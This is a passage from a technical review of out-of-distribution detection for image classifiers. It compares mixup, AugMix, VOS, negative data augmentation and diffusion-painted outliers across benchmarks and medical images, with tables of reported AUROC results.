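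Mixup gives a blend of 90% cat and 10% truck the label "0.9 cat, 0.1 truck". The blending weight $\lambda$, here 0.9, comes from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. Developers usually find that an $\alpha$ of about 0.2 works best, and at that value about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. Even so, almost every image the network trains on is at least slightly mixed.

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) restores the clean images to training by adding the ordinary classification loss on a clean image to the mixup loss on a blend, usually with equal weight. With clean images included, much larger values of $\alpha$ worked best, 10 or 20 instead of 0.2. At $\alpha = 10$, about 93% of blends take between 30% and 70% from each image.

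An equal blend of a cat image and a truck image looks like neither, and its label splits the probability between the two classes. RegMixup therefore resembles outlier exposure with outliers made from the training images, but the training targets differ. With ten classes, the target in outlier exposure would be a probability of 0.1 for every class, while the target in RegMixup is about 0.5 each for cat and truck.

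### Better accuracy, mixed results in detection

All three methods make classifiers more robust to changes in appearance, and outlier exposure can reduce that robustness. In the AugMix experiments, a network's error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 26.9% to 17.0% with random chains of image operations alone, and to 11.2% with the full method. None of the operations was among the test corruptions.

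Pinto and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, averaging results over five training runs. Their OOD score is normally the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The last three columns give the AUROC against each set of outliers.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | House numbers (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
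| Ordinary | 96.1 | 76.6 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
| Mixup | 97.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| RegMixup | 97.5 | 83.1 | 89.6 | 96.7 | 90.2 |
| AugMix | 96.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 89.0 |

Mixup improved both kinds of accuracy but made detection worse on every test set. Pinto and colleagues point out that this contradicts Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019), who had found mixup's uncertainty estimates reliable on OOD data. AugMix gave the best accuracy on corrupted images by a wide margin. It also improved detection on two of the three test sets, but detection fell by almost five points on the third, which contains house numbers.

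Zhang and colleagues included six kinds of augmentation in their OpenOOD experiments on ImageNet. The table shows the near-OOD AUROC for four of them. RandAugment applies random operations from a list much like AugMix's, and style augmentation repaints training images in other visual styles.

| Training | ImageNet-200, softmax (%) | ImageNet-200, ASH (%) | ImageNet-1K, softmax (%) | ImageNet-1K, ASH (%) |
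|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 83.5 | 82.9 | 77.5 | 82.2 |
| RegMixup | 84.1 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| RandAugment | 83.2 | 81.6 | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Style augmentation | 81.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 78.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps detection, and helps more when combined with a strong detector. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix with ASH had the best near-OOD score of any method they tried, at 82.2%. But their conclusion is based mainly on that dataset. On ImageNet-200, four of the six augmentations lowered the near-OOD score with softmax, and five lowered it with ASH.

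One possible reason is longer training. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used published networks where they could, and the published AugMix network was trained for 180 epochs, which is longer than usual. They trained the ImageNet-200 networks themselves, and AugMix gained only 0.2 points with softmax and 0.5 with ASH on that benchmark. The two benchmarks also differ in network size and number of classes, so training time may not be the explanation.

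Far-OOD results were less favourable. With ReAct, a detector that clips unusually high activations before scoring, five of the six augmentations lowered the far-OOD score on ImageNet-1K, and AugMix left it at 93.7%. PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar pictures, lowered the far-OOD score with ASH from 95.7% to 92.2%.

Augmentation helped more in the full-spectrum test, where the detector should also accept altered images of known classes. AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% with softmax, and from 61.2% to 69.7% with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with stored features from the training data. The larger gain makes sense because AugMix trains for a similar goal. But with GradNorm, a detector based on gradients, all six augmentations lowered the far-OOD score, in the worst case from 83.5% to 70.0%.

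### Fifty-six ways to train the same network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) make the widest comparison of training recipes. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K but in different ways, including augmentation, training against attacks, and first learning features without labels. None had been tuned for OOD detection. They ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight sets of new-class images that ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images imitating faults such as a broken sensor.

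Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detection, but they often compared networks of different designs and sizes. Krumpl and colleagues kept the design fixed and found that detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and declined beyond that.

This pattern is stronger below 76.2% accuracy than above it. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, and most of the networks had been trained against adversarial attacks, which lowers accuracy. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. The result is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically improve detection, but weak evidence that accuracy itself harms it.

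Individual recipes differed far more than you would expect from the correlation. The table gives each network's AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets. The first network comes from the group trained against attacks, but its attack strength was zero, so it was effectively trained normally.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strength zero | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 88.1 |
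| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels. TorchVision 2 combines mixup and CutMix with several other techniques. AugMix and mixup reached almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by more than five points, so the kind of augmentation affects out-of-distribution detection.

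The choice of detector matters too. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of outlier and another 21% to the pairing of recipe and detector, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone. Several strong detectors, including ASH and ReAct, performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually test new detectors on. That may explain why RegMixup helped softmax and hurt ASH on the same ImageNet-200 network. The way ASH deletes activations may work better with some activation patterns than with others.

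Detectors based on distances or broader feature statistics were more robust across training recipes. Four vision transformers behaved similarly in a smaller test.

### Invariance can remove the cue that marks an outlier

The more closely a network's predictions for an image and its altered copies agree, the less those predictions can depend on whatever the alteration changes. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the digits 0 to 8 and augments the images with 180-degree rotations. The classifier learns to give an upside-down 6 the same output as an upright one, so it loses orientation as a cue for telling a 6 from a 9. The 9 is a new class, but because it looks like an upside-down 6, the classifier will probably label it "6" with high confidence and the detector will accept it.

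AugMix makes much smaller rotations, but its other operations might also remove useful cues. The drop in its AUROC against house numbers would fit this explanation. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in simple visual properties, and AugMix may have taught the network to ignore some of them. A CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC against house numbers also fell, from 79.7% to 76.6%. The cause of these drops is conjecture, because Pinto and colleagues compared whole methods and did not vary one operation at a time. A direct test would train two networks that differ in a single operation, then compare them on outliers that differ from the training images mainly in the property that operation changes.

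The same explanation could apply to the style augmentation result on ImageNet-200, since changing an image's style makes its texture an unreliable cue to its class. But accuracy also fell, from 86.4% to 83.4%, and a less accurate classifier might be worse at detection for other reasons.

Yang, Zhou and Liu provide better evidence that discarding style can hurt detection. Their detector subtracts a style score, and it did much worse than the energy score at identifying textures as out-of-distribution. They changed the score but not the training images, so this is only an indirect test of augmentation.

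Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation may have the opposite effect and improve detection by making the network rely less on spurious features. Networks often learn such features, for example fine high-frequency patterns that occur with a class but don't define it. An outlier that happens to contain the same pattern can then look like an inlier. They offer this as a potential explanation and did not test it.

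The two accounts are compatible. A feature that is useless for telling cats from trucks may still help tell both from an outlier. Whether losing that feature hurts detection depends on which outliers share it.

### Mixed labels lower confidence on genuine inliers

Pinto and colleagues found direct evidence that mixup makes networks less confident about ordinary images. They took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, made 20 blends of each pair, from almost pure to evenly mixed, and measured the entropy of the predictions. An ordinary network was confident about nearly all the blends. A network trained with mixup was less certain at almost every mixing weight, including those that left one image clean or almost clean. With RegMixup, entropy stayed low when one image dominated the blend and was high when the two were mixed more evenly.

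Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, give a mathematical account of this. They prove that mixup is equivalent to moving every image and every label towards the average of the training set, and then adding random noise that averages to zero. The label becomes

$$\tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is now the average label in the training set and $\bar{\theta}$ is the average share of the larger image in a blend. For $\alpha = 0.2$, that share is about 0.90. With ten equally common classes, the target for the correct class therefore falls from 1 to about 0.91, and the target for each of the others rises from 0 to about 0.01.

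Lower confidence reduces the AUROC only if it changes how the scores rank the images. A target of 0.91 can change the ranking because it limits the gap between the correct logit and the rest. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so clear inliers can reach very large gaps. With targets of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and training shrinks larger gaps. An outlier that resembles a known class may reach the same gap, and then the detector cannot separate it from a clear inlier.

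This calculation uses average labels. A network that could estimate exactly how much an image had been mixed would still give clean images full confidence. The entropy measurements suggest that real networks cannot estimate this well enough.

Results on ImageNet are consistent with this. Using the largest logit as the score and nature photographs from iNaturalist as the outliers, Krumpl and colleagues measured an FPR95 (lower is better) of 30.6% for the original network, 57.7% with mixup and 70.9% with CutMix. For ReAct, FPR95 rose from 16.8% to 40.5% with mixup and 58.5% with CutMix. With both augmentations, the largest logits of inliers and outliers covered a narrower range and overlapped more. The networks' internal features were also more compressed, so softer labels may not be the only cause.

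Low confidence can be an advantage on corrupted images. In the calibration tests by Hendrycks and colleagues for AugMix, mixup raised the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.7% to 13.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but lowered it from 23.0% to 11.4% on corrupted ones. The ordinary network was badly overconfident on corrupted images, so lowering its confidence on all images brought confidence closer to accuracy there. A developer who checked only mixup's calibration on corrupted images would miss the damage to OOD detection.

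RegMixup shows that mixed labels do little harm if the network also learns from clean images, at least when the score comes from the class probabilities. It changes both how many clean images the network sees and how strongly images are mixed, so comparing it with mixup doesn't show how much each change contributes.

### A strong alteration can change the true class

If 9 is one of the trained digits, turning a 6 upside down produces a proper example of another known class, so the model learns the wrong label for it. Researchers call this manifold intrusion. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a bird whose class changes when its colours are altered, but they do not measure how often such changes occur or how they affect a detector.

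AugMix partly protects against this by using short chains of operations, blending the result with the original, and never applying the label directly to the altered image. But the consistency term still pulls the predictions for the two images together, so if the altered image really shows another class, the term also pulls the original's prediction away from the right answer.

Applying AugMix on top of mixup raised the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 11.2% to 13.3%. The AugMix paper names manifold intrusion as a possible reason, but this explanation is a guess.

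Mixup can cause the same problem without any colour change. A hypothetical example is a classifier that grades an eye disease as absent, moderate or severe. An even blend of a healthy retina and a severely diseased one might look like a moderate case, but its label would give "moderate" a probability of zero. The network would then learn to give real moderate cases lower confidence, and the detector might flag them. How often this would happen depends on whether blended retinas really look like moderate disease.

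### Colour, texture and orientation can carry the diagnosis

All the measurements in this section come from everyday photographs and similar images, where changing the colour or angle usually doesn't change the class. A blue or slightly tilted truck is still a truck. In medical images, colour and orientation can be part of the diagnosis. Uneven colour is one of the signs of melanoma, and a mirrored chest X-ray can look like dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart points to the right side of the chest.

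Training a skin classifier to ignore colour could therefore make it confuse known diseases or miss an unlisted disease that differs from a listed one mainly in colour. This is conjecture, because it extends the earlier failures to a new setting and the evidence comes only from photographs. Colour augmentation might instead help if colour differences come mostly from cameras, by stopping the detector from flagging ordinary melanomas photographed with a new camera.

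AugMix leaves out operations on colour, contrast and brightness to keep the training separate from the test corruptions, rather than to preserve useful cues. A developer who adds colour changes when training a medical classifier cannot assume that the AugMix results will carry over.

Random mirroring is so routine that even the ordinary networks in the AugMix experiments trained with it. Because every network had learned to treat left and right alike, the results cannot show how mirroring affects detection. A chest X-ray classifier would need a separate test in which one network trains without mirroring and the outliers include reversed anatomy.

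## Making outliers instead of collecting them: feature samples, altered images and generated images

Mixup and CutMix produce images that don't look like real photographs. The training recipes in the previous section treat these images as inliers, but a developer could use them as outliers and avoid collecting any. Researchers have also made outliers by sampling points from a network's features and by generating new images. All of these methods require guessing where real outliers will lie.

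### Sampling the tails of each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, make outliers as vectors, not images (VOS stands for Virtual Outlier Synthesis). Just before its last layer, a classifier turns each image into a feature vector. Du and colleagues assume that the features $h(x)$ of each class $k$ form a Gaussian cloud:

$$h(x) \mid y = k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$$

Each class has its own mean $\mu_k$, but all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, which sets the size and shape of the clouds. During training, VOS keeps a queue of recent features for each class and uses them to update its estimates of the means and covariance. It then samples 10,000 points from each cloud and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier.

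Suppose the features have two dimensions. Class A is centred at (−3, 0) and class B at (3, 0), and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The least likely of 10,000 points from class B typically lies about 4.3 from B's centre, in a random direction.

An ordinary classifier might compute the logits as $-2x$ for A and $2x$ for B, where $x$ is the first coordinate. The centre of B then has an energy of −6.0. A virtual outlier at (7.3, 0), on the side away from A, has an energy of −14.6, so it scores as more familiar than the centre of the class. VOS is designed to correct this overconfidence far from the data.

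A small extra network $\phi$ turns the energy into a probability $g$ that a point is real, and an extra loss trains it on real features $h$ and virtual outliers $v$:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\phi(E)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}} = -\log g(h) - \log\big(1 - g(v)\big)$$

Du and colleagues add this loss only in the last third of training, because the Gaussian fit is poor until the features separate the classes.

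The virtual outliers pass only through the classifier's last layer, which is linear, and this limits how well energy alone can separate them from inliers. For two points at equal distances on opposite sides of a class centre, the average energy can never be higher than the energy at the centre, whatever the layer's weights. In the example, the outliers at (7.3, 0) and (−1.3, 0) have energies of −14.6 and −2.6, which average −8.6. The network $\phi$ can compensate by also classifying very low energies as outliers. A detector that uses plain energy after VOS training has to rely on changes in the features.

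The outlier at (−1.3, 0) is also only 1.7 from the centre of class A, closer than about 23% of A's own points. VOS checks only that a point is unlikely for the class it came from, so when classes are this close together, it trains the detector to reject ordinary members of a neighbouring class.

As the number of dimensions grows, the least likely samples from a Gaussian cloud lie relatively closer to the typical ones. In 128 dimensions, a typical point lies about 11.3 standard deviations from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 lies at about 14. VOS therefore relies on real outliers lying just outside the known classes, in any direction. But a new class can fall inside a known one, as dogs fell inside the cat class in the test by Li and colleagues. Virtual outliers around the cat cloud would not directly train a detector to reject those dogs.

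### The original gains and the retest

Du and colleagues mainly tested VOS on object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They trained one on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and tested it on pictures from the COCO dataset that contained none of those classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects, VOS cut the share of outliers missed from 56.89% to 47.53%, and performance on known objects did not fall. They also compared several other kinds of outlier on the same task.

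| Outliers used in training | AUROC on COCO (%) |
|---|---|
| None, plain energy score | 83.7 |
| Blends of training objects (mixup) | 61.2–64.0 |
| Real features with added noise | 68.0 |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7 |
| Random Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 |
| Gaussian tails (VOS) | 88.7 |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.2 |

Using random noise in feature space as outliers gave almost half of VOS's improvement over the plain energy score, although noisy copies of training images had failed as outliers in 2018. Using real photographs as outliers worked slightly better than VOS.

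On CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged over six far-OOD test sets rose from 91.88% with the plain energy score to 94.06% with VOS, while accuracy barely changed. Zhang and colleagues later retested VOS in OpenOOD, averaging results over three training runs.

| Classifier | Near-OOD, energy (%) | Near-OOD, VOS (%) | Far-OOD, energy (%) | Far-OOD, VOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
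| CIFAR-100 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The only clear gain was on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. The differences on CIFAR-10 were smaller than the variation between runs, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.3%. Du and Li, who helped develop VOS, also worked on the retest, so it is less likely that the method was run incorrectly.

Different test images may explain part of the disagreement. The original six test sets included LSUN-Resize, a collection of shrunken scene photographs, which Zhang and colleagues left out because its images contain "obvious artifacts" that make detection trivial. The two studies also used different networks. Du and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 network with a pretrained one, so some of the original gain could come from differences in training.

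The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Du and colleagues kept the ten least likely points per class instead of one, the AUROC fell from 83.4% to 74.3%. The outliers in these checks were PASCAL images with added speckle noise. Their objects still belonged to known classes, so the checks favoured settings that reject a covariate shift.

### Altering images until they stop being valid

*Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush and colleagues, 2021) makes outliers by altering training images. Its best alteration, jigsaw, cuts an image into four quarters and shuffles them. Others stitch together halves of two images, blank out a patch, or replace a patch with one from another image. These alterations preserve texture but destroy the overall layout, so a network has to learn the layout to tell altered images from real ones.

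The method assumes that no altered image could be a real one, but that the altered images still lie close to the real ones. Random noise is a valid negative example because it could not be a real image either, but it lies so far from the real ones that the network learns little from it.

A wrong assumption about which altered images count as outliers can do a lot of damage. Sinha and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and gave its discriminator, the network that learns to tell real images from fakes, altered images as extra fakes. They then measured the statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Using shuffled images reduced the distance from 18.64 to 12.61, but using mirrored images raised it to 124.32. A mirrored picture of a truck is still a valid picture of a truck, so the discriminator was learning to reject valid images.

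The same alteration could make sensible outliers from chest X-rays, where it imitates the reversed heart of dextrocardia.

Sinha and colleagues also used the discriminator's output to detect outliers. The table gives its AUROC with and without shuffled images in training.

| Test outliers | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 70 | 69 |
| House numbers | 75 | 61 |
| Places365 scenes | 35 | 58 |
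| Tiny ImageNet | 40 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63 | 64 |

The average rose from 57% to 63%, but detection of house numbers became much worse, and the result on CIFAR-100, the nearest set, hardly changed. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier does far better than either version. The AUROC for rejecting heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 56% to 63%. Sinha and colleagues count this as a success, although these images differ from the originals only by a covariate shift.

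### Does the alteration have to resemble the anomaly?

Altered images are especially common in anomaly detection, where a network trains on normal images without class labels and must flag anything else. Earlier work found that the best alteration depended on the task. Rotation worked well for telling airplanes from birds, but on small industrial defects such as scratches it averaged an AUROC of 73.1%, compared with 90.9% for cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere in the image.

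Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, tested this dependence on 420 tasks. In 60 of them, the anomalies were normal images changed by a known operation, such as flipping or cutting out a patch. In the other 360, the anomalies were real images from other classes. They used three detectors:

- A denoising autoencoder learns to restore the original image from an altered copy, and flags images that it reconstructs badly.
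- An augmentation predictor learns to identify which alteration it sees, and flags images on which it guesses wrong.
- DeepSAD pulls the features of normal images towards a fixed point and pushes those of altered images away from it.

In one example, a detector trained on flipped images found flipped anomalies with an AUROC of 98%. When training used images with a patch cut out instead, the AUROC for the same anomalies was 67%. The high score is unsurprising, since the detector had effectively trained on labelled examples of the test anomaly. A poor match between the altered images and the anomalies could make a detector worse than one trained without altered images, which is a more informative result.

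For anomalies with a missing patch, Yoo and colleagues tried 13 alterations with the denoising autoencoder. Only the three that cut or pasted patches clearly improved on a plain autoencoder, and some of the others reduced the AUROC significantly. For anomalies with inverted colours, DeepSAD improved with inversion and random colour changes, but also with flips and rotations, which look nothing like a colour inversion. An alteration's resemblance to the anomaly is therefore a strong but incomplete guide to whether it will help.

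Detection can also improve on average while getting worse for some classes. With airplanes as the normal class and rotated airplanes as the training anomalies, DeepSAD got better at detecting birds, frogs and deer, and better overall, but worse at detecting cars and trucks. Cars and trucks had been easier to detect with the same kind of detector trained without altered images.

Yoo and colleagues conclude that the choice of alteration is a setting that researchers often, in effect, tune to the test. They make the same criticism of outlier exposure, because Hendrycks and colleagues used different outlier collections for CIFAR and ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues did have a practical reason, since Tiny Images has low resolution.

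A developer with only normal images cannot directly check how well an alteration matches the anomalies, so later work uses unlabelled data. Yoo's *DSV* estimates this match and uses the estimate to choose among trained detectors, with better results than many alternatives on 21 tasks. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) adjusts the alteration during training and tests this on 41 tasks. It relies on unlabelled validation data that already contain anomalies, so it can adapt only to the kinds of anomaly present in those data.

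### Painting outliers with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text description. Dream-OOD, a 2023 method from the group behind VOS, uses one to turn tail samples into images. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026), these samples are unlikely points from a feature space tied to text.

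Dream-OOD's outliers look like photographs, but the method still assumes that real outliers lie near the edges of the known classes, though in a different feature space. It also needs a diffusion model that can generate images from those regions. When Karzanov and Detyniecki tested it on unfamiliar dog breeds, it had an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without outliers.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, choose their outliers by name instead. An object detector in a car may draw no box at all around an object it doesn't know, so there is nothing for an OOD score to flag. They train it to find such objects in four steps:

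1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which gives a list of 90 including penguins, sofas and tyres.
2. Have a diffusion model paint these objects into street photographs, on empty road or in place of a known object.
3. Use a second network, which finds objects from text descriptions, to check each painted object and draw a tight box around it.
4. Fine-tune the object detector with one extra class for outliers.

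The table compares this with VOS and with an ordinary object detector, treating every box that detector draws as an outlier. All the test images are real photographs. The measure is average precision, which is higher when a method finds more objects, boxes them accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

| Training | Road obstacles (%) | Web pictures of road anomalies (%) | Lost cargo and debris (%) | Known classes (%) |
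|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 11.3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 42.2 |
| VOS | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 42.0 |
| Painted outliers | 47.6 | 25.2 | 29.8 | 40.6 |

VOS found only 16 of 557 road obstacles, while the detector trained on painted obstacles found 474. The comparison puts VOS at a disadvantage because VOS learns to evaluate proposed boxes rather than propose them. But it does show a limit of outliers that exist only as features, which can't train a network to locate objects in an image.

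Ilyas and colleagues then removed the 20 listed objects that also appeared in the test photographs. This lowered one network's score on lost cargo and debris from 32.0% to 30.5%, while removing 20 other objects instead lowered it to 31.5%. Another network's score fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the overlapping objects and to 25.1% without the other 20. The detectors therefore didn't need the test objects to be on the list, although shortening it lowered both networks' scores.

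This result seems to conflict with Yoo and colleagues' result, but the painted scenes matched the tests in other ways. Ilyas and colleagues placed isolated objects on the road, and the method worked best on photographs of isolated road obstacles. It did worst on the web pictures. Some of these show a flock of sheep, while no training image had more than three outliers. The web pictures also differ in viewpoint and scale, so the number of objects may not be the main cause of the poor results.

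A diffusion model can fail to replace an object as instructed. Of the 9,952 cars it was meant to replace, it generated cars again in 1,307 cases. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Loose boxes were far more harmful. Without the step that tightens them, the score on road obstacles fell from 46.9% to 1.3%.

After these corrections, every painted region with a label was an outlier, so the network could have learned to recognise traces of the diffusion model. But it also succeeded on real photographs, so it must have learned more than those traces.

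The amount of painting mattered less. Using a quarter of the painted images instead of the full set lowered the score on road obstacles from 48.7% to 46.4%, but it also reduced the loss on the known classes from 1.7 points to 0.4. In a separate comparison by class, bicycles and trailers lost the most, more than three points each. Both were already rare, and the painting had removed many of them.

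### Replacing the Gaussian tails

Karzanov and Detyniecki also work in feature space, but they object to the Gaussian clouds in VOS. Real classes can form clusters of different shapes, some round and some elongated, and tail samples can land in the gaps between classes, where they interfere with ordinary classification. Their evidence for the different shapes is a two-dimensional map of the features, which can distort the shapes of clusters.

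Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and another class has the reverse. Averaging the two in the shared covariance gives a standard deviation of about 2.15 in both directions. VOS then places the first class's outliers about 9.2 from its centre. An outlier directly above the centre is about 18 of the class's vertical standard deviations away, which makes it trivial to reject, while one directly to the side is only about 3 horizontal standard deviations away.

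Their method, Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis, finds the directions in which each class varies least and places outliers along them. It measures how far held-out training images lie from the class, in standard deviations, and keeps the outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances. In the example, this puts the first class's outliers 1.2 to 1.5 above or below its centre, if the cluster is Gaussian.

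The rule controls only an outlier's total distance from the centre, which matters a lot in high dimensions. In a 128-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the 95th percentile of that distance is about 12.5 standard deviations. A real point gets that far through small deviations in many directions. An outlier placed along a single direction is 12.5 standard deviations out in that direction, where real points rarely go beyond 3, so it may be easier to reject than the percentile suggests.

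Training then pushes the energies of real features and outliers apart. The loss as printed omits the minus sign from the energy, so taken literally it would push them in the wrong directions.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method on four tasks and used the plain energy score for every network in the table. The last two columns give the AUROC from their main comparison and the average from a separate check with five random seeds.

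| Task and outliers | No outlier training (%) | VOS (%) | Constrained, main result (%) | Constrained, five seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, with the colours swapped | 85.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| Dog breeds, with unfamiliar breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Industrial objects, with defects | 94.9 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Retinal photographs, with other eye diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |

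The method's main results average 93.5%, the best of all the methods compared. NCIS, a refinement of Dream-OOD, came second at 92.0%. But the method's five-seed averages are lower than its main results on three of the four tasks, and their overall mean of 91.4% would put it slightly behind NCIS. On digits and dog breeds, the five-seed averages are also below the figures for VOS. The gain on retinal photographs is more reliable, because the five-seed average is still about six points above VOS and varied little between seeds.

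Only the dog and retinal tasks test new classes. In the other two, the detector scores better by rejecting covariate shifts, since a red 3 is still a 3 and a cracked bottle still belongs to the class "bottle". Rejecting such shifts is the right goal for finding defects in a factory.

Some of the other baselines in the same comparison look unreliable. The largest logit scored 58.4% on dog breeds, 30 points below the energy score without outlier training. The two methods usually perform similarly, and on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD they scored 87.5% and 87.6%. The baselines may come from differently trained networks.

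Karzanov and Detyniecki also tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard near-OOD pair. VOS scored 87.1%. Replacing its Gaussian tails with constrained outliers, with the same loss, lowered the score to 83.6%, and the full constrained method scored 82.5%. The full method also did worse with the datasets reversed, scoring 72.5% against VOS's 76.5%.

One possible reason is that the method assumes outliers differ from a class in directions where its members barely vary. For example, cats vary greatly in colour and pose, and a new animal could differ from them mainly in those respects. Its features would then lie along the directions of greatest variation, where the method places no outliers.

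## Medical images: synthetic inliers in feature space, synthetic outliers in pixels

VOS samples points from the edge of each class in feature space and trains the detector to reject them, whereas Narayanaswamy and colleagues, in *Know Your Space*, sample the same kind of point but train the detector to accept it. To make outliers, they corrupt training images so badly that no diagnosis should be readable. A hospital could therefore calibrate a detector using only its own training data.

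Their main claim is that synthetic inliers work best as feature vectors and synthetic outliers work best as images. The group made the same case at a computer-vision workshop, in *Exploring Inlier and Outlier Specification for Improved Medical OOD Detection* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2023). The reported scores are high, but the evidence that the choice of space explains them is much weaker than the evidence that the method can work.

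### How the method makes its examples

Narayanaswamy and colleagues draw their inliers from the same kind of Gaussian distributions as VOS, fitted to queues of 1,000 feature vectors per class. Like VOS, they draw 10,000 points from each distribution, but they keep the 64th least likely point rather than the least likely, which is slightly less extreme.

For the outliers, the method picks one of two corruptions at random at each training step:

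- It applies AugMix at a very high strength, then cuts the image into 16 patches and shuffles them.
- It applies a random convolution, which replaces each pixel with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a square around it. The square is between 9 and 19 pixels wide.

AugMix and random convolutions were both developed to make classifiers more robust, so images altered by milder versions normally count as inliers. Here the altered images count as outliers only because the changes are severe, and the severity depends on image size. A 19-pixel square spans 59% of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 8% of a 224-pixel one. In a large skin photograph, the outline of a lesion might remain visible with its colours changed, and the detector would then learn to reject a known disease with an altered appearance.

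The loss is the margin loss from the first section, with margins of −20 for inliers and −7 for outliers. The inlier term covers only the sampled feature vectors. Real training images affect the network through the classification loss and their corrupted copies.

### Ten datasets and five comparisons

Eight of the datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. They show blood cells, colorectal tissue, skin lesions, retinal scans, kidney cells and abdominal CT slices taken in three directions. Narayanaswamy and colleagues enlarged these images to 32 pixels and trained a WideResNet, a fairly small network, for 100 epochs. For the two full-size datasets, ISIC 2019 skin lesions and the NCT collection of colorectal tissue, they used 224-pixel images and trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, for another 50 epochs.

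They held out some classes of each dataset as novel classes. On ISIC 2019, they held out benign keratosis, vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinoma, and trained on the remaining five diseases. Images from the other datasets served as modality shifts.

The ten datasets come from about six sources of images, so they are not fully independent. PathMNIST is a low-resolution version of the colorectal collection, DermaMNIST overlaps with ISIC 2019, and the three CT sets show the same scans from different directions.

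The method has five competitors. G-ODIN is a version of ODIN that needs no outliers for tuning. VOS uses feature samples as outliers, and NDA (negative data augmentation) uses corrupted images. Both use the plain training images as inliers, according to *Revisiting Inlier and Outlier Specification for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work. VOS++ and NDA++ use AugMix images instead. The table gives the AUROC on the two full-size datasets.

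| Method | Inliers | Outliers | Skin, modality shift (%) | Skin, novel class (%) | Colorectal, modality shift (%) | Colorectal, novel class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-ODIN | – | – | 70.9 | 65.7 | 91.8 | 53.8 |
| VOS | Training images | Feature samples | 54.9 | 72.3 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| VOS++ | AugMix images | Feature samples | 78.0 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 70.8 |
| NDA | Training images | Corrupted images | 80.7 | 71.7 | 98.7 | 67.5 |
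| NDA++ | AugMix images | Corrupted images | 79.5 | 75.3 | 59.0 | 72.3 |
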